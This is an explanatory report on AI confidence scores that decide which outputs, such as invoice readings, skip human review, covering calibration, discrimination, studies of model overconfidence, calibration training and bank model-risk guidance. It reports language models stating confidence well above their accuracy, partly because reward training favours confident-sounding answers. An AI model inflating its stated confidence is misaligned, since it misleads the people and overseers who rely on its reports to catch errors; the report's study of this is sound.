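# Validating and governing AI confidence scores that decide what gets automated

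## What is an AI confidence score, and how does it come to make decisions?

An AI confidence score is a number that estimates how likely an AI system's output is to be right. A system that reads invoices might return a total of $4,310 with a score of 0.93. The company's software compares the score with a threshold, say 0.9, and pays the invoice if the score reaches it. Otherwise, it sends the invoice to a clerk or a more capable model.

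Companies want confidence scores because even an accurate system is hard to automate without them. *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) argues that a model which does a task correctly 95% of the time cannot automate that task unless it also flags the other 5%. Almeida founded TypeSafe AI, which sells a model that returns confidence scores, so the argument suits the product. But *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the AI company Scale AI, makes much the same point from the buyer's side. It says that whether an agent that is right on 80% of cases is ready for use depends on whether anyone can pick out the wrong 20% and send them to a person.

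### Where the number comes from

A confidence score can come from four main sources: the model's own statement of its confidence, the probabilities it computes for each token as it writes, the agreement between its repeated answers, and a separate model that scores the output or makes the decision itself. A customer who uses a language model through a programming interface (API) can nearly always ask it for a number or repeat the question, but only some models provide token probabilities. The customer can also buy a separate scoring model.

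The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one. Researchers call the result verbalized or self-reported confidence. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) gives a typical prompt, which shows the model the question and its own full answer, then asks it to rate its confidence that the answer is correct from 0 to 100. The researchers divide that number by 100. In a variant that *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) describes, the model gives several guesses with a probability for each. Both methods work with any model that accepts text. But the model generates the numbers as text, and nothing in the procedure ties them to a record of how often it has been right before.

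A confidence score can be calculated from token probabilities. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. One way to get a score is to ask the model whether its answer is true or false and read the probability it gives to "true". *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) instead takes the point where the model has begun a confidence figure with "0." and reads the probabilities of the ten digits that could follow. Each digit counts as the midpoint of its range, so a 9 counts as 0.95. If the model puts 70% on 9 and 30% on 8, the score is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.92, whereas the written answer would most likely have shown only the 9.

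Whether a customer can see these probabilities depends on the model and its settings. On OpenAI's developer forum, the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message from models in the GPT-5 series, "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" (logprobs are the logarithms of token probabilities). In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer reports getting logprobs from those two models with reasoning switched off, but losing them when requesting output in a fixed data format, which an invoice system needs. According to OpenAI's *gpt 6 astra* page, customers cannot switch reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, though they can in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. If the restriction on reasoning models still applies, users of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol cannot get token probabilities at all.

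Agreement is therefore an attractive measure, because it needs no access to the model's internals. The customer asks the same question several times and counts how often the answer comes back the same. A precise estimate takes many runs. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, calculates how many are needed to estimate the share of "yes" answers with 95% confidence in the worst case, where the model splits evenly. A margin of error of 10 percentage points takes 97 runs, 5 points takes 385 and 1 point takes 9,604. Researchers commonly use far fewer. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* draws four answers to most questions, which by the same formula leaves a margin of about 49 points, though it partly gets round this by averaging the stated confidence of the runs that agree. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) acknowledges a more basic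 limit, which is that consistency does not guarantee correctness. For example, a model that reads a smudged 7 as a 1 may do so every time.

The fourth source is a separate model. Azure Content Understanding, Microsoft's document-reading service, uses one to give each extracted field a score between 0 and 1. Filcik (2026), in *From extraction to action*, stresses that this score is not the language model's own rating of its certainty, because a model that has misread a figure can describe the wrong answer as fluently as the right one.

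Decision models, as Roitman defines them, return a choice from a fixed set, a bounded score or a probability instead of free text. TypeSafe released one called Jev in September 2026. The software developer Willison (2026) explains in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* that the customer sends Jev a text and a list of questions. Jev returns a number between 0 and 1 for a yes/no question, and a probability for each option when the question is a choice. Microsoft followed in October with Microsoft-Decision-1, which Smith (2026) describes in *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model* as built for routing, verification and workflow control, among other jobs. Microsoft's *Use the Azure OpenAI Decisions API* (2026) documents a similar service that returns typed answers from an OpenAI model.

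Under Roitman's definition, a decision model can have poor probabilities, so the name does not guarantee good ones. *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages* (Islam, 2026) found that Jev's answers scored between 0.6 and 0.7 were right only 44% of the time. Willison worries that the customer gets a number without any reasons, even the unreliable ones a chat model would offer. The term "confidence" can also mislead. For choices and ratings, Jev also returns a value by that name, which AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* page explains is a summary of how concentrated the probabilities are. This value is not the chance that the answer is right. Two answers whose top option has the same probability can differ in concentration, depending on how the rest of the probability is spread.

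### Three uses

A confidence score, whatever its source, begins to determine decisions when someone sets a threshold and writes software that treats outputs above and below it differently. Coverage is the share of cases that the software then handles without human review. *Sem-Detect* (2026) describes a classifier that sorts academic peer reviews into human-written, AI-generated and AI-polished. At a threshold of 0.80, the classifier labels 79% of reviews automatically, with 94.7% accuracy on those, and flags the remaining 21% for a person. Raising the threshold normally increases accuracy on the automated cases but reduces coverage, so the choice of threshold depends on how serious errors are and how much work human review takes.

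**Routing to a stronger model.** A small, cheap model answers first, and only low-scoring cases go to a large one. *UCCI* (2026) measured the saving on 75,000 labelled queries from a production workload. The task was to find six types of entity in text, and the score came from the gap between the probabilities of competing tokens. The raw gap was a weak guide, but after the researchers fitted it to a labelled sample, routing cost 31% less than sending everything to the large model, at an F1 score (a joint measure of missed and false finds) of 0.91. Labelled queries from a real service are good evidence, though weaker than results from running the router in that service. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) tried the same idea in educational assessment, using the model's stated confidence, and cut costs by 49% to 81%, depending on the model family. The study chose its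 thresholds on the same data it used for evaluation, which makes the result look better than it should.

Filcik describes an unnamed large insurance organization that used Microsoft's confidence scores to decide which extracted values most needed human attention. Filcik reports that review work fell by nearly 50% compared with previous solutions, and credits calibration against representative documents rather than a single threshold. This is a vendor's account of its own customer, and the drop in review does not by itself show how many errors were in the values people stopped checking.

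**Action without review.** *When to Trust the Map* (2026) describes this use in detail, though for a design rather than a running system. The design scores proposed matches between published software vulnerabilities and a catalogue of threats to cars. Its three-tier policy confirms a match automatically, sends it to an analyst, or holds it for more evidence. In the strictest mode, confirmed matches go into the vulnerability registry and no analyst looks at them again. The insurer probably does something similar in a different way, since a value that skips review still ends up in somebody's records.

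One gate can combine all of these. *Jev by TypeSafe AI in Workflow Orchestration and Process Intelligence* (Waehner, 2026) describes a pattern in which high-confidence cases proceed, medium-confidence cases go to a language model, low-confidence cases go to a person, and every decision is logged.

### Calibration and discrimination

A score can be good in two largely unrelated ways, which people who buy or report on scores often confuse.

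Calibration is how closely a system's confidence scores match its accuracy. About 70% of the answers scored 0.7 should be right, and the same should hold at every other level. A system is overconfident if its scores are higher than its accuracy and underconfident if they are lower. Underconfidence also costs money. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) tested a system that classifies surface defects on industrial products and sends images scoring below 0.90 to human review. Of 270 test images, 237 went to review. The system had classified 223 of those correctly with scores between 0.60 and 0.90, and both of its errors were among the 14 images that scored below 0.60. A threshold of 0.60 would have caught both errors with 14 reviews instead of 237, though nobody could have known that before seeing the correct labels.

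Expected calibration error, or ECE, puts calibration into one number. Sort the answers into groups with similar scores, take the gap between the mean score and the accuracy in each group, then average the gaps with each group weighted by its size:

ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in group − mean score in group|

Zero is perfect.

Discrimination is how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones, regardless of the scores' actual values. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Random scoring gets 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gets 1.

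Roitman uses three spam filters to show that a score can have one of the two properties without the other. The table below applies this to invoices, using invented figures. An AI reads 1,000 invoices and gets 800 right, and the table compares three confidence scores for those same readings.

| Score | Values given | Readings that are right | ECE | AUROC | Paid at a threshold of 0.9 | Errors among those paid |
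|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.80 to all 1,000 | 800 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Inflated | 0.98 to 750, 0.90 to 250 | 735 and 65 | 0.16 | 0.92 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Corrected | 0.98 to 750, 0.26 to 250 | 735 and 65 | 0 | 0.92 | 750 | 15 |

The flat score is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it is the same for every invoice. The inflated score ranks invoices well, but it is 0.90 for a quarter of them, of which only 26% are right, and they all pass the threshold. Its ECE is that quarter times the gap of 0.64, or 0.16. The corrected score keeps the inflated score's ranking and changes only the numbers. A company that has labelled cases can make this correction, called recalibration, but it can't fix the flat score.

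Filcik reports that an update improved Microsoft's confidence scores by up to 14% in AUROC, but AUROC measures ranking, so a buyer still does not know whether a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of being correct. *Sem-Detect* calls its scores well calibrated because correct predictions average 0.91 and incorrect ones 0.72, but this is evidence of discrimination. The scores may also be calibrated, but the two averages cannot establish it.

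Better discrimination can reduce the number of cases that people have to review. Chatrath and colleagues ran 16 AI systems on 750 clinical-audit cases, asking, for instance, whether a patient developed kidney injury after a scan. Each system gave a verdict and a stated confidence, and a policy either accepted the verdict or passed it to a clinician. GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Sonnet 5 72.5%. To reach a target of 76% for the human and AI together, clinicians had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Since the two systems were almost equally accurate, the most likely explanation is that Sonnet 5's confidence scores better separated its mistakes from its correct verdicts.

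### The invoice company

A company that receives 10,000 invoices a day might use an AI to read each one and return a confidence score. The company then pays any invoice that scores 0.9 or more without reviewing it.

The score has to refer to the whole invoice. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) defines confidence for a financial document as confidence that the complete set of critical facts is correct. Many tools instead score each field separately, which makes a large difference. Suppose an invoice has five critical fields, such as supplier, amount, currency, bank account and due date, and each scores 0.9. If the scores are calibrated and the errors are independent, the chance that all five fields are right is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

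On a typical day, 7,000 invoices reach the threshold, so coverage is 70%, and the other 3,000 go to clerks. The 7,000 have a mean stated confidence of 0.96. If those scores were accurate, 4% of the invoices, or 280, would be wrong. Their true accuracy is 90%, so 700 are wrong, and the company makes 420 more bad payments a day than the scores predict. A manager might miss the problem by comparing the 90% with the threshold of 0.9, which is the lowest score the company accepts and well below the average.

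If an AI misread one invoice in ten and clerks checked a random sample of all invoices, the company would know the error rate within days. Here the clerks see only the invoices that scored below 0.9, which include none of the 700, so the score determines which errors the clerks can catch. The company learns about any of the others only if a supplier complains, and a supplier who was overpaid has little reason to.

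The errors that clerks find are a poor guide to the rest, because they come from the invoices with the lowest scores. Suppose an update from the AI's developer inflates the scores further without changing accuracy, so that 8,000 invoices a day now reach the threshold and clerks have 2,000 to check instead of 3,000. The clerks find fewer errors and the review bill falls, but wrong payments increase.

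## How well does stated confidence predict whether current models are right?

Current language models usually state more confidence than their accuracy justifies. In studies from 2026, the excess ranges from a few percentage points to more than 50. The scores often help somewhat in identifying wrong answers, but how much they help varies widely between tasks. A model that looks well calibrated on one task can be poorly calibrated on another.

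### How far confidence exceeds accuracy

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested AI agents on a task fairly close to invoice processing, answering questions from a folder of financial documents. One leading model from each of six developers answered each of 41 questions three times. Each time, the agent had to return an answer, a confidence from 0 to 100 and a list of the files that supported the answer. The folder held only the files needed for the answer in the easier condition, and also held irrelevant files in the harder one.

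OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 of its answers in the easier condition a confidence of 90 or more. Its confidence averaged 98.5, but only 83% of the answers were right. In the harder condition, its confidence on answers in that range averaged 98.4, and 81% were right. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had confidence much closer to its accuracy in the same range, averaging 94.5 in the easier condition, where 94.8% of answers were right, and 93.5 in the harder one, where 88.9% were right. It was still overconfident on answers it scored from 80 to 89, only 65% of which were right in each condition.

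Suppose a company had accepted every answer scored 90 or more in the easier condition and reviewed the rest. It would have accepted all 21 of GPT-5.6 Sol's errors. For Fable 5, it would have reviewed 26 answers and caught 8 of the model's 13 errors.

These gaps are probably somewhat too large, because the grading program marked some right answers wrong over their format, for example by not matching "$8.4M" to "$8.4 million". When Sánchez allowed for such variants, 46 answers changed from wrong to right across the 12 combinations of model and condition, raising accuracy by an average of about 3 percentage points per combination. That is too little to close a 16-point gap unless most of the corrections fell on one model. The audit also found that 72% of the six models' wrong answers in the harder condition had a stated confidence of 80 or more, but a provisional regrading cut this to about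 50%. With only 41 questions, each accuracy figure also has a margin of error of 7 to 8 points.

Exam-style questions produce the same pattern. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) tested eight models on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university-level questions with images, and all eight were overconfident on average. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 was the best calibrated, with a gap of 10 points between confidence and accuracy, while the widest gap was almost 60 points.

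In research mathematics, one study found a gap of 51 points between a model's stated confidence and its success rate. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to pick 100 open problems in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. It put its chances at 62% on average and succeeded on 10%. This selection makes the result look worse than a random sample would, because problems the model overrated were more likely to be picked. A company that automates every case scored above 0.9 selects cases in the same way, so it is also more likely to include those its model overrates.

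Agents that work through many steps are overconfident too. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, tested five open-weight models (models whose trained parameters are published) on web research and expert-level exam questions, and had them report their confidence at every step. Halfway through, mean confidence was 77%, but only 31% of attempts eventually succeeded, and the ECE was 0.46. By the end, mean confidence had fallen to 65% and the ECE to 0.34. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, found GPT-5.1 overconfident on all five benchmarks tested, which covered online shopping, simulated household chores and copies of real websites. Its ECE ranged from 0.24 to 0.66.

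### The task matters more than the model

The best measurement of how much the task matters comes from *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026), which tested five decision models, including Jev, on 9,852 texts from six datasets. The models judged whether each text contained a particular kind of error, such as a false fact, a claim its source does not support or a failure to follow instructions. For comparison, the researchers asked GPT-6 Sol for a verdict with its own probability estimates.

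Jev and three others were mildly overconfident, with ECEs between 0.08 and 0.14. GPT-6 Luna, which the researchers ran as the fifth decision model, had an ECE of 0.19, and GPT-6 Sol had one of 0.16. Among the decision models, the dataset accounted for 58% of the variance in overconfidence and the choice of model for 15%. Confidence exceeded accuracy by an average of 14 points when the models checked whether a response had followed instructions, but by only 7 points when they checked claims against a source. GPT-6 Luna, however, was most overconfident on the source checks, with a gap of 31 points. Each kind of error came from only one or two datasets, so the study cannot separate the effect of the task from that of the particular texts.

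Frontier chat models vary in the same way. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, showed six models three handwritten answers to an exam question about happiness and asked them to match each answer to a writer aged 17, 28 or 45. Lee chose the answers to mislead, with the most formal one written by the 17-year-old. DeepSeek V4's mean confidence was 88%, but it got 23% of the matches right, below the one in three expected from guessing. Three of the models Sánchez audited also took Lee's test, and Sánchez gave those three a chart-reading quiz as well. The table compares two of them, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, across these tasks.

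| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol: mean confidence | GPT-5.6 Sol: right | Fable 5: mean confidence | Fable 5: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading values from charts (Sánchez) | 97.9% | 97.1% | 89.3% | 97.1% |
| Financial documents, easier condition (Sánchez) | 98.5% | 82.9% | 91.8% | 89.4% |
| Matching texts to ages, no context given (Lee) | 64% | 63% | 67% | 94% |

GPT-5.6 Sol stated almost the same confidence on charts as on documents, so it looks calibrated on charts only because it got nearly all of them right. Fable 5, which had the better scores on documents, was underconfident by 8 points on charts and by 27 on the age test. A company using Fable 5 for similar tasks would send many correct answers to review.

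### Whether inflated scores can still rank answers

A company can still use confidence scores that are too high if wrong answers score lower than right ones. Lee's study has the most discouraging evidence that they do. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence matched its accuracy almost exactly on the age test, but its confidence in individual answers did not correlate with whether they were right (r = −0.02). DeepSeek V4's didn't either. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o were more confident when wrong, so automating only their high-confidence answers would have selected the worse ones. Only Fable 5 had a positive correlation, and it was weak (r = 0.12). But all 3,225 scored responses concern the same three texts. If one misleading text makes a model confidently wrong, repeating it hundreds of times will produce a negative correlation that may not exist in ordinary work.

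Liu and colleagues' larger and more varied sample gives a better estimate. Each decision model's average AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.73, which is well above chance but far from reliable. GPT-6 Sol, for example, gave a confidence of 0.9 or more to 88% of its verdicts, including 69% of its errors. A company that reviewed only verdicts below 0.9 would therefore check 12% of the verdicts and catch 31% of the errors.

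Final scores did much better in Li and colleagues' study of long tasks, where AUROC averaged 0.85 despite the large ECE. Flagging every attempt with a final confidence below 0.9 caught 76% of the failures, and 88% of the flagged attempts had failed. Since about 62% of attempts failed, these averages imply that roughly a third of the answers scoring 0.9 or more were still wrong. Such a score is useful for deciding which answers to check or redo, but not for estimating how many errors will get through. In the same study, restarting attempts with low final scores led to higher accuracy than stepping in partway, for a similar number of steps.

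Scores given partway through an attempt were much less useful. At the halfway point, no measure the researchers tried had an average AUROC above 0.60. They attribute this to agents repeatedly changing course. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web searches, agents changed direction at least once in 87% of attempts, and an average of 8.5 times per attempt. A score given at step 10 may therefore refer to a lead that the agent drops at step 12. Coding agents change direction less, probably because their actions alter files, which limits what they can do next. For three models on coding tasks, AUROC at the halfway point was already between 0.66 and 0.78.

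Matsnev shows how a confidence score can seem to rank attempts well for the wrong reason. On the household chores, multiplying together the confidence figures from every step gave an AUROC of 0.91 with the simplest prompt. Replacing the figures with random numbers gave 0.92, and the length of the attempt alone gave 0.96, so the combined score mostly reflected the tendency of long attempts to fail. On the shopping tasks, the real figures did slightly better than length, so they contained some additional information. Asking for more confidence figures may reduce task success, which averaged 28.6% with the simplest prompt and 27.0% with the one that asked for the most uncertainty reports.

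Automated grading provides some of the best evidence for simply asking a model how sure it is. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026), seven open-weight models judged whether students' science answers met a marking criterion, using about 22,800 responses. Stated confidence had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.166, compared with 0.229 for agreement between five runs and 0.235 for token probabilities. Measuring agreement used five times as much compute and gave most answers the same score, because all five runs reached the same verdict in 89.5% of cases.

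Even so, a school could not have automated much of its grading. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was the best calibrated of the seven. On one set of short science answers its ECE was 0.081, but at an error rate of 5% the school could have accepted only 11.5% of its grades without review. The highest share for any model was 19.5%. GPT-OSS-120B graded 79% of these answers correctly, and most of its confidence scores fell between 0.7 and 0.9. Such scores can be fairly accurate and still leave very few grades that are 95% likely to be right. Its AUROC was 0.66, so the scores did not pick out those few grades well either.

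Other methods sometimes work better than asking a model how confident it is. For the larger models in the grading study, token probabilities ranked answers slightly better than stated confidence did on two of the three datasets. Li and colleagues found that stated confidence beat token probabilities throughout, but a measure based on eight runs beat both on expert-level exam questions. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier comparisons in which the wording of the prompt made a large difference and no method was best in every case.

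### Why stated confidence is too high

Researchers have proposed several causes, which probably act together. The first is how developers train models. A language model initially learns to predict text, and this training penalizes it for giving a low probability to the word that comes next. The average penalty is lowest when the model assigns each word its true probability, which encourages calibration. Later training often uses rewards instead. A person or program scores the model's answers, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the score depends only on correctness, a wrong answer gets the same score whether the model's stated confidence was 50% or 99%. If people do the scoring and prefer answers that sound confident, the model learns to sound confident.

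Lee summarizes a 2026 paper by Xie, Liu and Yao which found that training models to imitate example answers tends to produce calibrated confidence, while three common reward-based methods produce overconfidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports an experiment that gives this account limited support. After researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, with rewards for correct answers alone, its expected calibration error (ECE) fell slightly on mathematics, from 0.34 to 0.32, and rose on general reasoning, from 0.47 to 0.52. The model was still overconfident after the training, but most of that overconfidence was already present before it.

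A second cause is that models mostly use the top of the scale, which makes it harder for the scores to separate right answers from wrong ones. Before any confidence training, Qwen3-8B and two other small models gave fewer than 5% of their answers to mathematics problems a score below 0.5, and the scores for their wrong answers also clustered near the top. In the grading study, 86% of the scores from stated confidence and token probabilities were above 0.8.

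A model's confidence score may not reflect all of its uncertainty. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) gave Qwen3-4B short logic puzzles, such as whether a pencil is in the blue box when the clues rule out only one of the two other boxes. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of the unanswerable puzzles when it replied in words like "is" or "might", 27% when it could reply "I don't know", and 80% when it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5.

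The researchers then looked inside the model for the patterns of activity behind these responses and found that certainty was the default. A small group of features had to override it before the model would express doubt. Amplifying 20 of those features corrected about 94% of the overconfident answers given in words, but only 1 of the 241 overconfident ratings, because the model was already giving the rating "5" a probability of about 95%. This result comes from one small model answering without step-by-step reasoning, and the rating question was ambiguous, since a model could be certain that a puzzle has no definite answer.

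The third proposed cause is that a model's stated confidence reflects its commitment to an answer more than the evidence for it. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model answers a question and states its confidence, then sees its answer again and chooses whether to show it to a user or replace it with "I don't know". The stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The researchers argue that the same internal state underlies both the stated confidence and the choice. If so, the stated confidence is not an independent check on the answer.

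*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* also cites 2025 work by Seo and colleagues, which attributes part of the overconfidence to a different fault in models, whose confidence estimates take too little account of the particular answer they have given. The two explanations are hard to reconcile fully, and they may apply to different models. Either would produce scores that stay high when the answer is wrong.

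### Training models to state better confidence

Developers can make the stated number affect the reward. One method, RLCR, gives the model the reward

R = z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. A right answer at 0.9 earns 0.99. A wrong answer costs 0.81 at a confidence of 0.9 but only 0.04 at 0.2.

The squared term is the Brier score, which is a proper scoring rule: a forecaster gets the best expected result by stating the true probability. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the expected penalty is

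p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last part does not depend on c, so the average penalty is smallest when c equals p. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.21 if the model states 0.7 and about 0.27 if it states 0.95.

In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors*, this reward cut Qwen3-8B's ECE on mathematics from 0.34 to 0.14 and raised its AUROC from 0.72 to 0.82. On general reasoning, which the training did not cover, ECE fell less, from 0.47 to 0.31, and AUROC rose less, from 0.66 to 0.69.

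The bunching of scores limits the reward's effect. A model learns only from the confidence values it tries, and the researchers prove that the push towards or away from any value is proportional to how often the model states it. If a model almost never states 0.3, training barely pushes it towards 0.3, even when 0.3 would be right. After the training, accuracy was 39% lower on a hard mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, but mean confidence was only about 10% lower.

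The researchers' remedy, CalibSFT, is an extra stage before the reward training that teaches the model to use the whole confidence scale. For each question, they collect 50 answers and give each one a target halfway between the share of the 50 that were right and its own score, which is 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. If 60% were right, the right answers get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3. They then select examples so that every target value appears equally often. The model learns confidence from all the selected answers, but learns reasoning only from the right ones. With this stage added, ECE after the reward training fell to 0.09 on mathematics and 0.18 on general reasoning, and accuracy did not fall. An ECE of 0.18 on unfamiliar tasks is still larger than GPT-5.6 Sol's gap on Sánchez's documents. The experiments also used small models and questions with known answers,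 so it is unclear how well the method would work on a frontier model or on a company's paperwork.

Commercial models may also be improving. On Lee's test, confidence and accuracy differed by 60 points for GPT-4o, from 2024, and by 1 point for GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model also declined to answer in 15 sessions, which the older one never did. Lee considers this consistent with deliberate training by OpenAI. Sánchez's results suggest that the improvement does not extend to every task.

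### What an organization can infer about its own task

The invoice company should assume that a model's stated confidence is too high until its own records show otherwise, but it cannot take the size of the correction from a published study. If it lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's scores by the 16 points that Sánchez measured, they might be reasonably accurate on questions that require searching through contracts. On simple chart reading, the same correction would make an almost exact score 15 points too low. One invoice can involve both kinds of work, because reading a printed total is much like reading a chart, while checking that total against a purchase order and a contract is closer to Sánchez's document questions. The company may need a separate correction for each.

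Published rankings of models are also weak evidence. Liu and colleagues found that, for decision models, the dataset explained 58% of the variance in overconfidence and the choice of model explained 15%. If the same is true for invoices, the company will learn more from testing an average model on real invoices than from reading about the best one. Sonnet 5 had the best calibration on the exam-style questions and the more useful scores in the clinical audit by Chatrath and colleagues, which is a reason to shortlist it.

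The tendency of scores to bunch is more likely to carry over, because it appears in small and large models and on many kinds of task. The company can check for it before labelling any invoices, by running a day's invoices through the model and counting how many score 0.9 or more. If nearly all do, as with GPT-5.6 Sol on the financial documents, a threshold of 0.9 will send almost nothing to the clerks, however accurate the model is.

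The number of cases a user could automate at a fixed error rate, when a study reports it, is a better guide than ECE to what the company might save. If the company's scores worked as well as GPT-OSS-120B's did on short science answers, and it limited errors to 5%, it could pay 1,150 of its 10,000 daily invoices without review, compared with the 7,000 it pays that way now.

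## Do the rules for bank models cover AI confidence scores?

The rules for bank models only partly cover AI confidence scores. In April 2026 three US agencies replaced their main guidance on bank models, and the new text excludes generative AI (systems that produce text or other content). It therefore doesn't cover a language model that outputs its own confidence score. It may cover a statistical layer that corrects the model's scores, but it probably doesn't cover a fixed rule to pay every invoice scoring 0.9 or more.

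None of this binds a company that isn't a bank. The invoice company could still use it, because most of the advice would work for a confidence score. Bank supervisors have spent 15 years working out how an organization should check a number before acting on it.

### The 2011 guidance

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a letter known as SR 11-7 in April 2011. They said model risk arises when a model is wrong or when people use a sound model for a job it does not suit. They expected banks to keep an inventory of their models, document each one well enough for an outsider to follow, validate it, and review it at least once a year.

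They also wanted effective challenge, which is critical review by people who can get a model changed. The law firm Orrick, in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), notes that the 2011 text made this depend on "incentives, competence, and influence". If an analyst at the invoice company suspects that the AI's scores are too high, the analyst needs to know enough statistics to show that the gap between 96% confidence and 90% accuracy is not due to chance. The analyst's bonus should not depend on how much review work the AI saves. And once the analyst has shown that the gap is real, someone has to raise the threshold. If any of these is missing, the company may keep making the same 700 bad payments a day, even with a critical report on file.

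The letter went into much more detail. Orrick lists sections on verifying computer code, early warning metrics and override analysis, the study of cases where staff overrule a model. The letter also covered the reporting lines and pay of the people who validate models.

The Federal Housing Finance Agency issued guidance similar to SR 11-7 to the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2013, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, adopted SR 11-7 itself in 2017. Orrick reports that banks' service providers also relied on it heavily, which probably helped it spread to other industries. A firm that sells a fraud score to banks has to produce validation documents for them, and can then show the same documents to a retailer or an insurer. The inventory, independent review and comparison with real outcomes that SR 11-7 calls for also make as much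 sense for a hospital's model as for a lender's.

The guidance was expensive to follow. Orrick describes substantial spending on validation cycles, documentation and organizational structures. It also says that industry feedback and recent OCC comments suggested people were applying the guidance more rigidly than the agencies intended, especially at small banks.

### What the 2026 guidance changed

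On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced the letter with new guidance. The Federal Reserve issued it as SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), and the OCC sent it to national banks in Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC's bulletin also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring models. The table draws mainly on Orrick's comparison.

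| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods that apply statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories | Only complex methods, with "mathematical" removed; simple arithmetic and deterministic rules do not count |
| Most relevant to | Banks with $1 billion or more in assets | Banks with over $30 billion in assets |
| Effective challenge needs | Incentives, competence, influence | Expertise, independence, standing and influence |
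| Who validates | Detailed advice on reporting lines and pay | Rigor of the review matters more than the organization chart |
| Generative and agentic AI | No mention | Out of scope |
| If a bank does not comply | No explicit assurance | No supervisory criticism for that alone |

How closely a bank should check a model now depends largely on its materiality, which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to business decisions, and a bank can measure it in money. Purpose is what the model is for, and a model that helps to meet regulatory requirements or manage financial risk is generally more material. The bank then considers materiality alongside the model's inherent risk, which rises with complexity, doubtful assumptions and poor input data.

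Suppose a bank with $50 billion in assets pays its own suppliers with the same system as the invoice company, and the average invoice is $2,000. The 7,000 invoices that skip review each day total $14 million. If a developer's update raises that number to 8,000, exposure rises to $16 million a day, even though nobody at the bank has changed the model or the threshold. The agencies accept very light treatment of a model that a bank considers immaterial, but that treatment includes watching for conditions that could make the model material. Here the bank would have to track coverage as well as accuracy.

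Validation still has three parts. One of them, conceptual soundness, covers the model's design, assumptions, choice of data and the developer's own tests. A language model's stated confidence would be hard to defend on these grounds, because nothing ties it to the model's past accuracy. Where theory helps little, the agencies suggest that interpretability measures or comparison with other models may be more practical. For instance, the bank could test whether stated confidence or agreement between repeated runs on the same invoices better identifies the errors.

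Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what happened. It is the most useful of the three for a confidence score, because a bank can check "90% likely to be right" against corrected invoices. But the bank has recorded outcomes only for the invoices its clerks reviewed. The agencies let the method depend on what data a bank has, and do not discuss systems whose own output determines which outcomes the bank sees.

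In ongoing monitoring, a bank repeats the checks as products, clients, data and markets change. A bank that rents a language model should also repeat them when the developer updates it. When performance moves outside the limits a bank has set, the agencies suggest adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding the model. They say validation generally happens before first use, but they allow for urgent cases in which a bank starts early, tells the people affected about the model's limitations, and caps its use or monitors it more closely. For the invoice system, a cap could mean sending every invoice over $5,000 to a clerk until validation is finished.

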